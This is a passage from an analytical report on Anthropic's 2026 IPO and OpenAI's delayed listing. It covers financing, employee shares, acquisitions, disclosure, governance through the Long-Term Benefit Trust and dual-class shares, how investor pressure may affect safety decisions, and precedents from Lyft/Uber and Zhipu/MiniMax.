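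OpenAI's costs are harder to total because it has not published an S-1. It has reportedly cut its spending plans to about $600 billion by 2030. Before that cut and this year's fundraising, HSBC estimated, in a figure Nolan cited, that OpenAI would be $207 billion short even if its revenue reached $213 billion by 2030. OpenAI has since raised $133 billion, which would leave a $74 billion gap if nothing else had changed. The smaller spending plans should reduce the gap further, unless revenue falls short of HSBC's forecast.

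If its near-term forecasts hold, OpenAI can get through 2027 without an IPO. It expected to use about $85 billion of cash in 2026 and 2027 combined, well below the $133 billion it raised.

### Can private investors provide the same money?

The main objection to Bloomberg's argument is that private rounds in 2026 were as large as the record IPOs.

| Sale in 2026 | Type | New money for the company |
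|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | Private | $122 billion |
| Anthropic, May | Private | $65 billion |
| SpaceX, June | IPO | About $86 billion |
| OpenAI, by early November | Private, still open | $11 billion |
| Anthropic, November | IPO | $91.6 billion |
| Anthropic, November | Private, alongside the IPO | $26 billion |

OpenAI raised more from private investors in March than Anthropic raised in its IPO and private sale combined. The commitments Anthropic disclosed that autumn contradict Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, which described the company after its private round in May as already having "more money than it can spend".

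Private investors can stop investing, and there are fewer of them than public investors. Friar told the Associated Press in April that public markets were "much bigger than the private markets". Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said in June that OpenAI had few other sources for the capital it needed. Associated Press' *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026) quotes both. In the summer Rolfes told Morningstar that OpenAI was already under financial pressure and needed public markets to fund its spending.

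OpenAI's autumn funding round, in which it initially sought about $30 billion, tested that view. By late October, the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round. Sources described it as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was also talking to SoftBank.

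OpenAI gave investors until Friday 30 October to commit, but demand fell short, and some investors reduced the amounts they had planned. The company then lowered its target to at most $20 billion and planned to approach family offices, which manage the money of very rich families, and wealthy individuals. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), on the hedge fund site HedgeCo, relays these details from CNBC and the Financial Times.

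The reported total was still $11 billion in early December, so OpenAI does not seem to have raised any more money since Anthropic's debut. It was still looking for up to $9 billion and had given investors more time to commit. Faisal quotes a financial adviser who described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

Remaining private was only part of OpenAI's difficulty. Shares in AI companies fell sharply on the day of OpenAI's October deadline, as investors questioned the industry's spending. Landymore writes that investors also feared tighter regulation after the Democrats won the November midterm elections. Yet in the same market, the public bought $93.5 billion of shares in Anthropic, whose losses were much smaller than OpenAI's.

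Public investors can stop buying as well. Anthropic would probably have had to accept less than the IPO price for any further shares it sold on 24 November. But a listed company can wait for its share price to recover and then sell to thousands of funds, while OpenAI had to persuade a small group of backers, many of whom had already invested heavily in it.

### Paying staff in shares

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares. While a company is private, it controls who can buy those shares, so staff may hold a fortune they cannot spend. In May Anthropic warned that it did not allow special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to hold shares for a group of investors, to buy its stock. Many of these vehicles claimed to own some. Axios expected Anthropic to do little to enforce the rule, partly because legal fights could delay its IPO (*Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share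 sales*, 2026).

Private companies can instead arrange for their staff to sell shares to investors. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, and the company planned another sale in 2026. These sales let employees raise cash for a house or a tax bill without a listing, but the company decides when they happen and how much each person may sell.

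On the first day of trading, Anthropic let its non-founder officers and directors, along with current and former employees and consultants, sell up to 10% of the shares that the lock-up covered for their group (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). The final limit was 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, or roughly four times what OpenAI's staff sold in 2025. It is not known how many they sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, so the sales could have been a large part of the total.

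The other shares become available in stages, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Date | Most shares that holders may newly sell | Who or what the release covers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Staff and non-founder officers and directors |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | Locked-up shares |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Locked-up shares |
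| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | Locked-up shares |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | Locked-up shares |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | Locked-up shares |

More shares are released after each set of results until none remain locked up. By 2 February, about 1.6 billion shares will have become available to sell, more than Anthropic sold to the public in its IPO. Many holders may keep their shares, but in his MarketWatch article the investor Michael Kramer expects the growing supply to put downward pressure on the price.

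In August, Anthropic was considering a different arrangement, with longer lock-ups than usual and a plan to let existing shareholders sell some of their stock in the IPO, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Anthropic (2026) announced that those shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering, so most of their selling will happen on the open market.

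#### Does a listing help to hire and keep people?

Job candidates can look up the value of listed shares and sell them once they own them, which Morningstar expected to help Anthropic with hiring. A candidate choosing between $1 million of Anthropic stock and the same amount of OpenAI stock has good reason to prefer Anthropic's, all else being equal, because OpenAI's stock may be hard to sell for years and its price comes from a few private deals.

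Nolan says a company benefits even before it lists, because few employees want to leave just before they can sell their shares, and new recruits may join in the hope of selling soon after the IPO. Anthropic has now used up much of this advantage. OpenAI can still use it to keep and attract people who believe it will list in 2027, though another delay would make that prospect less convincing.

After a listing, employees who have become rich can sell their shares and leave. Anthropic's lock-up does little to keep them, because it applies to former employees on the same terms as current ones. Companies retain staff mainly through vesting, in which employees earn their shares gradually and lose any unearned shares if they leave.

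New recruits also have less to gain. Anthropic's valuation at the IPO was roughly eight times its December 2025 valuation of $183 billion. Someone who received $1 million of shares at the lower valuation would have had about $8 million at the offer price, before allowing for shares issued since. Anthropic would have to be worth about $12 trillion for a recruit who joined at the IPO price to do as well. Nolan also warns that new employees may receive stock options after an IPO, which become worthless if the share price stays below a set level. Many large technology companies avoid this by giving staff shares outright.

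Anthropic's size causes much of this loss of potential, and OpenAI has the same problem even though it isn't listed. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to reach about $10 trillion to give a new employee an eightfold gain. A small AI start-up can offer a better chance of such a gain than either company.

Employees paid in listed shares can also watch their pay lose value. Shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its 2026 IPO, and employees who held on to theirs lost money, according to The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Anthropic's staff could sell only a tenth of their shares on the first day, when the price opened at $111.50. Five days later it closed below $82. The early sales reduced the risk of such losses but left most of their wealth tied to the share price.

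A listing probably helps Anthropic most in hiring experienced people who want shares they can easily sell, and less in hiring those who hope for another huge rise in the share price. By early December, Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks, too short for any effect to show up in either company's hiring.

### Buying other companies with shares

A company can pay for an acquisition by giving the target's owners new shares instead of cash. Morningstar says listed shares are more attractive to these owners because the owners can turn them into cash. The market price also gives both sides a starting point for valuing the buyer, so they only have to agree on what the target is worth. Paying in shares also leaves an AI developer more cash for its enormous computing bills.

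To buy a $10 billion company with shares, Anthropic would have had to issue about 122 million at its closing price on 24 November, but only 83 million on 3 December. A high share price makes acquisitions cheaper for existing shareholders, but sellers may hesitate to accept shares that can lose a quarter of their value within days.

Private companies make large purchases with shares too. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in its own stock. Four months before its IPO, SpaceX used private shares to acquire xAI, but Musk controlled both companies, which made agreement much easier. OpenAI's purchase is the better comparison, and it suggests that sellers will accept private shares from a company they expect to grow and eventually list.

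Anthropic's advantage is therefore greatest with sellers who want to cash out quickly or who doubt OpenAI's private valuation. More sellers may doubt that valuation now that it has fallen during the autumn fundraising. But OpenAI could offer listed shares too within months, so the delay would matter much only if the acquisition target were unusually important.

### Do business customers trust a listed company more?

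Friar suggested in April that listing improves a company's reputation. She spoke of the "credentializing moment of being a public company", when people check its balance sheet and the SEC supervises it. She said OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example in how it measured revenue. One natural reading is that listing would make customers trust OpenAI more, though the Associated Press does not report her saying so.

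Morningstar says that regular financial disclosures could give businesses more confidence in Anthropic. This is sensible, because a bank that builds its customer service around Claude needs to know that Anthropic will still be supplying it in five years and can afford enough computing to keep the service running. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* similarly advises customers to use the IPO to reassess the risk of depending on a supplier.

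Large customers can often ask a private supplier for financial information under a confidentiality agreement. Smaller ones rarely have the bargaining power, so they gain more from public accounts. But Anthropic's S-1 shows $900.9 billion of commitments that it can meet only if its revenue keeps growing, and a cautious buyer could take that as a reason to keep a second supplier.

Forrester doubts that the listing will win Anthropic much business. It argues that an IPO does not make Claude a better model or change which supplier wins a customer's most important work. But it expects going public to impose a discipline on Anthropic that business customers also want. That discipline could also raise prices if shareholders press Anthropic to earn more from each customer.

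Businesses were buying heavily from Anthropic while it was still private, and the available data give no sign that they were waiting for a listed supplier. By Anthropic's own figures, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Pejic cites research by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that gives Anthropic 55% of business spending on API access to language models, which lets businesses build the models into their own software. That is close to double OpenAI's share, though Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and so has an interest in the result.

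A proper test would compare how often similar customers chose Anthropic before and after November, adjusting for new models and price changes. The first full quarter after the listing won't end until March 2027, and even then it will be hard to separate the effect of public accounts from the appeal of a better model.

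## What a company gives up by going first

By going first, Anthropic gave up some secrecy. Its public accounts may reassure customers, but OpenAI can read them too and has published none of its own. Anthropic may also have accepted a lower price because investors had no similar stock to compare it with. Listing also exposed Anthropic, which promises to put safety first, to the demands of outside shareholders. It has to deal with those demands now, and OpenAI will face them too if it lists in 2027.

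### What OpenAI could read in the S-1

OpenAI can keep its draft private until about two weeks before its road show. Until then it can study Anthropic's finances in detail, while Anthropic has to rely on whatever OpenAI's investors pass to newspapers.

The table lists some of what Anthropic disclosed. The customer figures come from *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), and most of the supplier and margin figures come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The third-quarter ratio comes from the research firm Sacra.

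| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | Possible use to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers | The five largest brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026; 250 customers pay at least $10 million a year | Deciding which accounts to go after |
| Customer contracts | Many customers pay by usage and make no commitment beyond a year or so | Judging how easily they could switch |
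| Sales channels | Nearly half of first-half revenue came through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run | Negotiating with the same cloud companies |
| Suppliers | $630 billion of computing contracts, 70% of them non-cancellable; payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice | Seeing which capacity might come free |
| Margins | Revenue was 2.08 times computing costs in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third | Estimating how far Anthropic can cut prices |
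| Misuse | 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules | Estimating what stricter enforcement would cost Anthropic |

Anthropic's margin figures can help OpenAI set its prices. Anthropic spent about $48 on computing for every $100 of revenue in the second quarter and $58 in the third. Tully gives an adjusted operating margin of 10% for the first half of the year, so if Anthropic had cut all its prices by 10% and sold no more, that profit would roughly have disappeared. OpenAI could previously only guess how large a cut would do this. But Sacra points out that the computing costs cover more than serving customers, so they do not show what Anthropic earns on each sale. OpenAI is also in a poor position to start a price war, since its own adjusted loss exceeded its revenue in the third quarter.

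Anthropic's disclosure about misuse is more awkward. The 5% to 7% of revenue involved comes to roughly $2 billion of the nine-month total of about $33 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of it to distillation, in which a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If they are right, Anthropic was earning money from companies copying its product.

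Some of the S-1 works as advertising for Anthropic and could appeal to OpenAI's customers. Tully notes that 11,900 businesses were each bringing Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

Much of the rest was already known when Anthropic published it. Reuters had reported on a copy of the confidential draft on 29 September, almost a month earlier. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* ("Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Exposes Its Own Weak Spots"), a Chinese summary of that report by 龙, puts the share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's platforms at 47%, up from 11% in 2023. By Reuters' calculation, the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic also warned in the draft that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how much computing they give it and how hard they promote its models. Amazon and Google,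 which compete with Anthropic in AI, therefore had less to learn from the S-1 than OpenAI did.

OpenAI can also learn from how Anthropic handled the process. Morningstar quotes Buyer, the IPO adviser, as saying that going first can be an advantage or a disadvantage, because the second company can learn from the first one's difficulties. The SEC normally publishes its comments on a company's drafts, and the company's replies, no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. From mid-December, OpenAI's lawyers should be able to read Anthropic's correspondence with the SEC and see, for example, whether the staff questioned how Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners.

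### When an early listing is worth the disclosure

Vojislav Maksimovic and Pegaret Pichler modelled this problem in *Technological Innovation and Initial Public Offerings* (2001) for a new industry whose profitability is uncertain. A company can raise money privately, which costs more but keeps its information among a few investors, or sell shares to the public, which costs less but lets competitors see the price. If the price is high, other companies learn that the industry is worth entering, and one with better technology may take the market.

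In simplified form, a company should list early if

*saving on finance > added risk of losing its market × value of what it would lose*

A company deciding whether to list early should count only the risk that disclosure adds, since competitors might have overtaken it anyway. Suppose listing early saves the company $5 billion, and losing its lead would cost it $200 billion. If disclosure raises the chance of that loss by one percentage point, the expected cost is $2 billion and the company should list. At four points, the expected cost is $8 billion and it should wait. For a company with $500 billion to lose, a one-point rise would cancel out the saving.

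An early listing therefore suits a company whose lead is hard to copy, even for a competitor that has read its accounts. Anthropic fits that description in some ways. Its main competitors entered the market years earlier and did not need to see its share price to know that AI might be profitable. New competitors would need tens of billions of dollars for computing. Anthropic's technical lead is less secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models went through a weak period against OpenAI's in the third quarter, but OpenAI made those gains without seeing the S-1.

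The saving on finance is harder to judge. Anthropic had raised $65 billion privately in May at a high valuation, so it had willing private investors. But it might not have found another $117.6 billion on similar terms six months later, and OpenAI's difficulties in the autumn suggest that private money was getting scarcer. On balance, the model supports Anthropic's decision, mainly because the S-1 gave existing competitors useful details but nothing that would let them build a better AI model.

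### The price of having no comparable

Anyone who buys OpenAI's shares in 2027 can use Anthropic's price as a guide. Anthropic's first buyers had no such guide and risked paying too much, so they may have wanted a discount.

The first-day gain gives a rough measure of the discount. The first reports put Anthropic's IPO at $81.3 billion, which at $83 a share is about 980 million shares. Stan gives the first day's closing price as just over $97, or $14 more than buyers in the offering had paid:

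*980 million shares × $14 = about $13.7 billion*

Anthropic and the shareholders who sold alongside it would have received that much more by selling at the closing price of $97. Including the underwriters' extra shares raises the figure to almost $16 billion. The 313 million shares Anthropic sold privately at $83 add another $4.4 billion, although the seven companies that bought them might not have agreed to pay the closing price.

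The cost looks smaller as a percentage of the company. At $97 a share, Anthropic and the other sellers could have raised the same $81.3 billion by selling 838 million shares. They sold about 140 million more than that, or roughly 1% of all existing shares.

Even so, $13.7 billion is an upper estimate of what Anthropic lost by being first, because most IPOs are underpriced whether or not a similar company is already listed. US IPOs since 1980 have gained an average of close to 19% on their first day, according to data collected by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Anthropic gained 17%, so by that standard being first may have cost it nothing. If a company of its size would normally have gained only 10%, the offer price should have been about $88, and the extra discount comes to $5 billion.

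The closing price may also exaggerate what Anthropic could have charged, because the float was so small. Three trading days later the shares closed below $83, which made the offer price look slightly too high.

A first-day gain would not include any discount that buyers on the exchange also demanded. In late October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, above the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic sold its shares. Investors may have valued Anthropic lower because they had nothing to compare it with. But before the sale, Anthropic had reported slower growth and AI shares had fallen, and either could explain the difference.

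### Who can put pressure on Anthropic?

Once a company is listed, investors judge it every three months. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how this could affect safety. In the example, a company has promised customers a new model and reserved computing capacity to run it. The safety team wants more time for tests, the sales team wants to release the model, and the finance chief can see that a delay would reduce the quarter's revenue. Sharma thinks investors should ask who at the company can insist on the delay if the chief executive objects.

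Shareholders who dislike a delay can normally vote against the directors, but at Anthropic they have little chance of winning. Before the IPO, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with plans to give the founders extra votes, partly to protect them from outside shareholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the arrangement Anthropic adopted.

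| Class of share | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |

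In its S-1, Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to change the result of any vote. Investors have become used to such terms. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US had more than one class of shares, according to Ritter's data.

The founders' control has limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Outside investors could therefore decide questions that divide the founders, which might well include whether to accept a costly safety delay. The share also disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

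#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust to protect its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees receive no dividends from the Class T share and cannot sell it, so they do not gain from a higher share price.

In a serious dispute, the trust can count on replacing three of the seven directors, one short of a majority, although news reports often describe it as choosing four. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee.

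The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together "neutralize" the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 the same way.

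Other critics doubt that the trust would start such an argument. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Verge that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports his view, since the four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist.

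The trust has a direct say in some releases. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for release relies heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report, according to Sharma. This rule is most needed in a race, when a company would be especially tempted to make that argument.

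#### Lawsuits

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that this matters in a takeover. Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered whether he was the right owner.

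Shareholders can also sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and listing makes this much easier. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders who bring such a suit against a private company must own at least 2% of its shares, but $2 million of shares is enough if the company is listed. At the offer price, the shares Anthropic had already issued were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% of them came to about $22 billion. The lower threshold also applies to investors who think the directors have given too much weight to safety and too little to profit.

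Enforcing the trust's own rules is far harder. Sharma found in the filed agreement that, to bring a case, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes, have held them for a year, and keep them until the case ends. Nobody who bought in the IPO can meet that condition before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company have their own rights to enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to have agreed to any change.

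#### The share price

Public investors can still sell, which can lower the value of the shares held by nearly everyone who makes decisions at Anthropic. NPR estimates that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion and that the company's 5,300 employees together own about $232 billion of shares, an average of almost $44 million each. Tallarita expects the share price to react when a safety decision hurts profits, which would give investors a reason to pressure the company. Employees might pressure it too, since the lock-up will prevent them from selling most of their shares for months.

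This pressure was weaker before the IPO. Employees of a private company also want its valuation to rise, but they see a new price only every few months. Anthropic's staff can now see within minutes how a delay affects their own wealth.

### How OpenAI's safeguards compare

OpenAI gives its nonprofit parent more formal power than Anthropic gives its trust. Under its October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every OpenAI director and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also promised Delaware's attorney general that on safety and security, its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns.

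But the Foundation has much more to gain from a high share price. Its stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, funds its charitable work. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board at that time, so in a dispute they would largely have been supervising themselves. Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the Foundation's directors but have less power.

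OpenAI might change these terms before it lists, as Anthropic did when it added the founders' share. Going second lets OpenAI see how investors respond to Anthropic's arrangement and how well the trust handles its first disagreement. If Anthropic's shares keep trading well, OpenAI's bankers will find it harder to argue that investors won't accept a nonprofit in control.

### What happens to research after an IPO

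Shai Bernstein examined a related drawback in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). He compared about 1,500 US companies that completed an IPO between 1985 and 2003 with about 300 that filed for one and then withdrew. Simply comparing listed and private companies would be misleading, because companies often go public after a successful period of research and might have slowed down anyway.

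Companies may also withdraw an IPO because their prospects are poor. To account for this, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A falling market leads some companies to cancel for reasons that have little to do with their own research, which makes the comparison closer to a random experiment.

Shai Bernstein's paper "Does Going Public Affect Innovation?" measured the quality of companies' research by how often later patents cited their patents. After an IPO, quality fell by about 40% relative to companies that withdrew their IPO filings and stayed private, while the number of patents did not change significantly. Inventors at the newly listed companies were about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less important work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other businesses with valuable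 patents.

The results are a warning for Anthropic, whose employees can now afford to leave. But most of the companies in the study were far smaller, and patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, where developers keep many of their methods secret. Bernstein found a weaker effect at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, perhaps because these managers faced less pressure from investors, and Anthropic's founders are better protected from that pressure than most. An IPO would also affect OpenAI's research in the same way, so Anthropic's disadvantage would last only until OpenAI lists.

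### Does a race to list make AI less safe?

Going public could make a company less cautious about safety. In the months before an IPO, it wants to report fast growth and has the most to lose from postponing a product. Afterwards, it has to meet investors' expectations every quarter. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their models' safeguards as they faced more competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions.

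Anthropic's filing partly supports her view. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to competitors if the plan failed. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry does the same. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and parts of the safety movement that helped create it.

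However, Kreps and Tallarita describe incentives, and neither points to a test that Anthropic cut short for its IPO. Competition between AI developers was also intense long before either company hired IPO lawyers. When Altman told the DealBook Summit that the companies were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war", which he called a bad thing, he was talking about building AI. He has ruled out a 2026 listing, giving safety as a reason in an interview quoted in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). His decision suggests that the race to list was easier to leave than the race to build AI.

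The opposite argument is that listing forces companies to be more open about risks. A company can leave an embarrassing fact out of a blog post, but investors can sue if it leaves something important out of an S-1. Gadinis expects far more information from listed AI companies, partly because the law requires it and partly because they want investors to trust them. Critics of Anthropic's trust can now check its powers in the charter and trust agreement that the company had to file.

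Readers of the S-1 disagree about how frank it is. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that its safeguards might fail. Fried took this as a sign that Anthropic wants every investor to know about the danger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. Both have a point. The warning is unusually stark for an IPO, but listing everything that could go wrong also protects a company from lawsuits, and it can do this without changing how it tests its models.

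Listing first also brought Anthropic more political attention. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, and on the day of the debut protesters gathered outside the company's offices, as Stan reports.

Amodei responded on the day that the IPO had made it easier for Anthropic to act responsibly. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, according to NPR, adding that the company was now in a stronger financial position. Sharma wants boards to calculate what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a release, and for Anthropic that calculation partly supports Amodei. The company's commitments for the year from October average about $18 billion a quarter, and the money it raised in November could cover them even if a delayed model brought in nothing. But a delay would probably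 lower the share price, and the people deciding on it own many shares.

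## What earlier races and studies of IPOs show

Lyft and Uber, the two largest US ride-hailing companies, raced to go public in 2018 and 2019, and commentators made many of the same arguments about going first. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of AI models, listed one day apart in January 2026. Economists have also studied thousands of ordinary IPOs to see whether a company's listing hurts its competitors.

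### Lyft and Uber

In October 2018, banks were telling Uber that it could be worth about $120 billion, while Lyft hoped for a little over $15 billion. Uber had planned to list in the second half of 2019, but Fortune (2018) expected it to move sooner to compete with Lyft. Both companies submitted confidential drafts to the SEC on 6 December 2018. Similarly, in January 2026 OpenAI was the better-known company and was reportedly speeding up its plans while Anthropic got ready.

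Investors gave two reasons why the order of listing might matter. Jim Williams, whose firm advised clients on both companies' shares, said that by listing first you could "control your destiny" without worrying about how your rival's shares were trading. Franklin and Somerville (2018) wrote in *Uber's dominant size may rob smaller Lyft of its IPO oxygen* that an IPO as large as Uber's would probably use up most of investors' appetite for ride-hailing. A Recode article reposted by Low (2018) predicted that if Lyft listed first, investors who wanted an American ride-hailing company would have "one option only: Lyft", and Lyft could choose the measures by which analysts judged the industry.

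Some people close to Lyft thought it had already missed its best chance to go public, in 2017, when Uber was dealing with sexual harassment allegations, a huge data breach and federal investigations. Lyft had waited because it wanted to increase its revenue first. Anthropic, by contrast, listed while its rival was in trouble, two months after Altman had given safety as his reason for waiting.

Others thought the race was a distraction. Axios' *Breaking down the Uber-Lyft-Slack IPO rush* (2018) accepted that the first company would set the story and the valuation multiple for investors, but predicted that "first to market won't much matter". Ovide's *The IPO Race for Uber and Lyft Isn’t Against Each Other* (2018) said Uber should worry more about whether its business made sense. Neither company necessarily needed money urgently, and Uber had $7.3 billion in the bank. Experts PBS consulted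 thought both wanted to be ready in case a recession made it harder to raise capital, which would explain the near-simultaneous filings even if they weren't racing.

Lyft went public six weeks before Uber, selling 32.5 million shares at $72 each (Kelleher, 2019, *Lyft Prices IPO at $72 a Share, Valuing Company at $24 Billion*). Kelleher (2019) wrote the next day that underwriters had reported orders for 20 times the shares available, and that the price opened at $87.24 before slipping back.

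| | Lyft | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 29 March 2019 | 10 May 2019 |
| Offer price | $72 | $45 |
| Money raised | $2.34 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Valuation at the offer price | $24.3 billion | about $82 billion |
| First closing price | $78.29 (up 8.7%) | $41.57 (down 7.6%) |
| Price at the end of 2024 | about $13 | about $60 |

Santosh Rao, whose firm had invested in Lyft, told Marketplace (2018) that investors would give a growing company "a few quarters to show profits". Lyft's shares closed below the offer price on their second day of trading. By 9 May 2019, when Uber priced its IPO, Lyft's shares had fallen to about $55.

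The fall in Lyft's share price probably cost Uber money. At $72 a share, Lyft was valued at about 11 times its 2018 revenue of $2.2 billion. The same multiple would have valued Uber, which had revenue of $11.3 billion, at about $127 billion, close to what the banks had suggested. At $55 a share, Lyft's multiple was 8.6, which would have valued Uber at $97 billion, but Uber went public at only $82 billion.

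Lyft's price does not explain the whole difference. Uber was growing more slowly, so it would probably have had a lower multiple anyway, and a US-China trade dispute was pushing share prices down that week. Uber had also lowered its target valuation earlier, and was reportedly seeking $100 billion when it published its S-1 on 11 April (Abril, 2019, *Uber’s IPO Filing Shows How Much of a Lead It Has*). Still, OpenAI has reason to take the episode seriously, because Uber had to sell its shares just after investors had lost money on Lyft.

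Going first seems to have helped Lyft raise money. At $55 a share, the same 32.5 million shares would have brought in about $1.8 billion, $550 million less than at $72. That comparison assumes Lyft would have sold its shares at $55 if it had waited until May to go public, which nobody can know. The extra money came from the people who bought at $72, and most of those who kept their shares did badly.

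The order made no visible difference to how the companies fared later. By the end of 2024, Uber's shares were a third above their offer price and Lyft's were more than 80% below theirs. Uber had begun the race with about five times Lyft's revenue, a food delivery business and operations in more than 70 countries. The day before Uber's debut, Lashinsky (2019) warned that "it's tough to learn anything from an IPO". His examples included Microsoft and Oracle, whose shares performed weakly after their offerings, and Facebook, whose IPO he called a disaster.

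Nolan's point about selling before a better alternative arrives fits Lyft well, because Lyft was weaker than Uber. It applies less to Anthropic, which was stronger than OpenAI by the time it listed and had less to fear from a comparison.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax listed there the next day. Zhipu was the first developer of large AI models anywhere to complete an IPO, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it.

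| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $558 million | $619 million |
| Offer price | about HK$116 | HK$165 |
| First closing price | HK$131.50 | HK$345 |
| First-day gain | 13% | 109% |

The second company therefore had a much better debut, but it gained little from watching the first. According to Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026), MiniMax had told investors by 5 January that it would charge HK$165, the top of its price range. Zhipu's shares had not yet traded. MiniMax's share price then more than doubled on its first day, giving its investors a paper profit of about $675 million, more than the company had raised. If MiniMax had waited a few weeks, it might have used Zhipu's share price to ask for more. OpenAI, by contrast, will have had months to study Anthropic's share price.

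Zhipu's listing also didn't use up the demand for AI shares. Individuals ordered more than 1,830 times the MiniMax shares available to them, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026). Zhipu's share price is better evidence, because orders on that scale are no more reliable than those for Unitree, the robot maker in Kedrosky's example. Zhipu's shares rose 20.6% on the day MiniMax listed, according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). If investors had regarded the two companies as substitutes and had little money to spare, they should have sold Zhipu to buy MiniMax. Instead, MiniMax's success seems to have made them keener on both.

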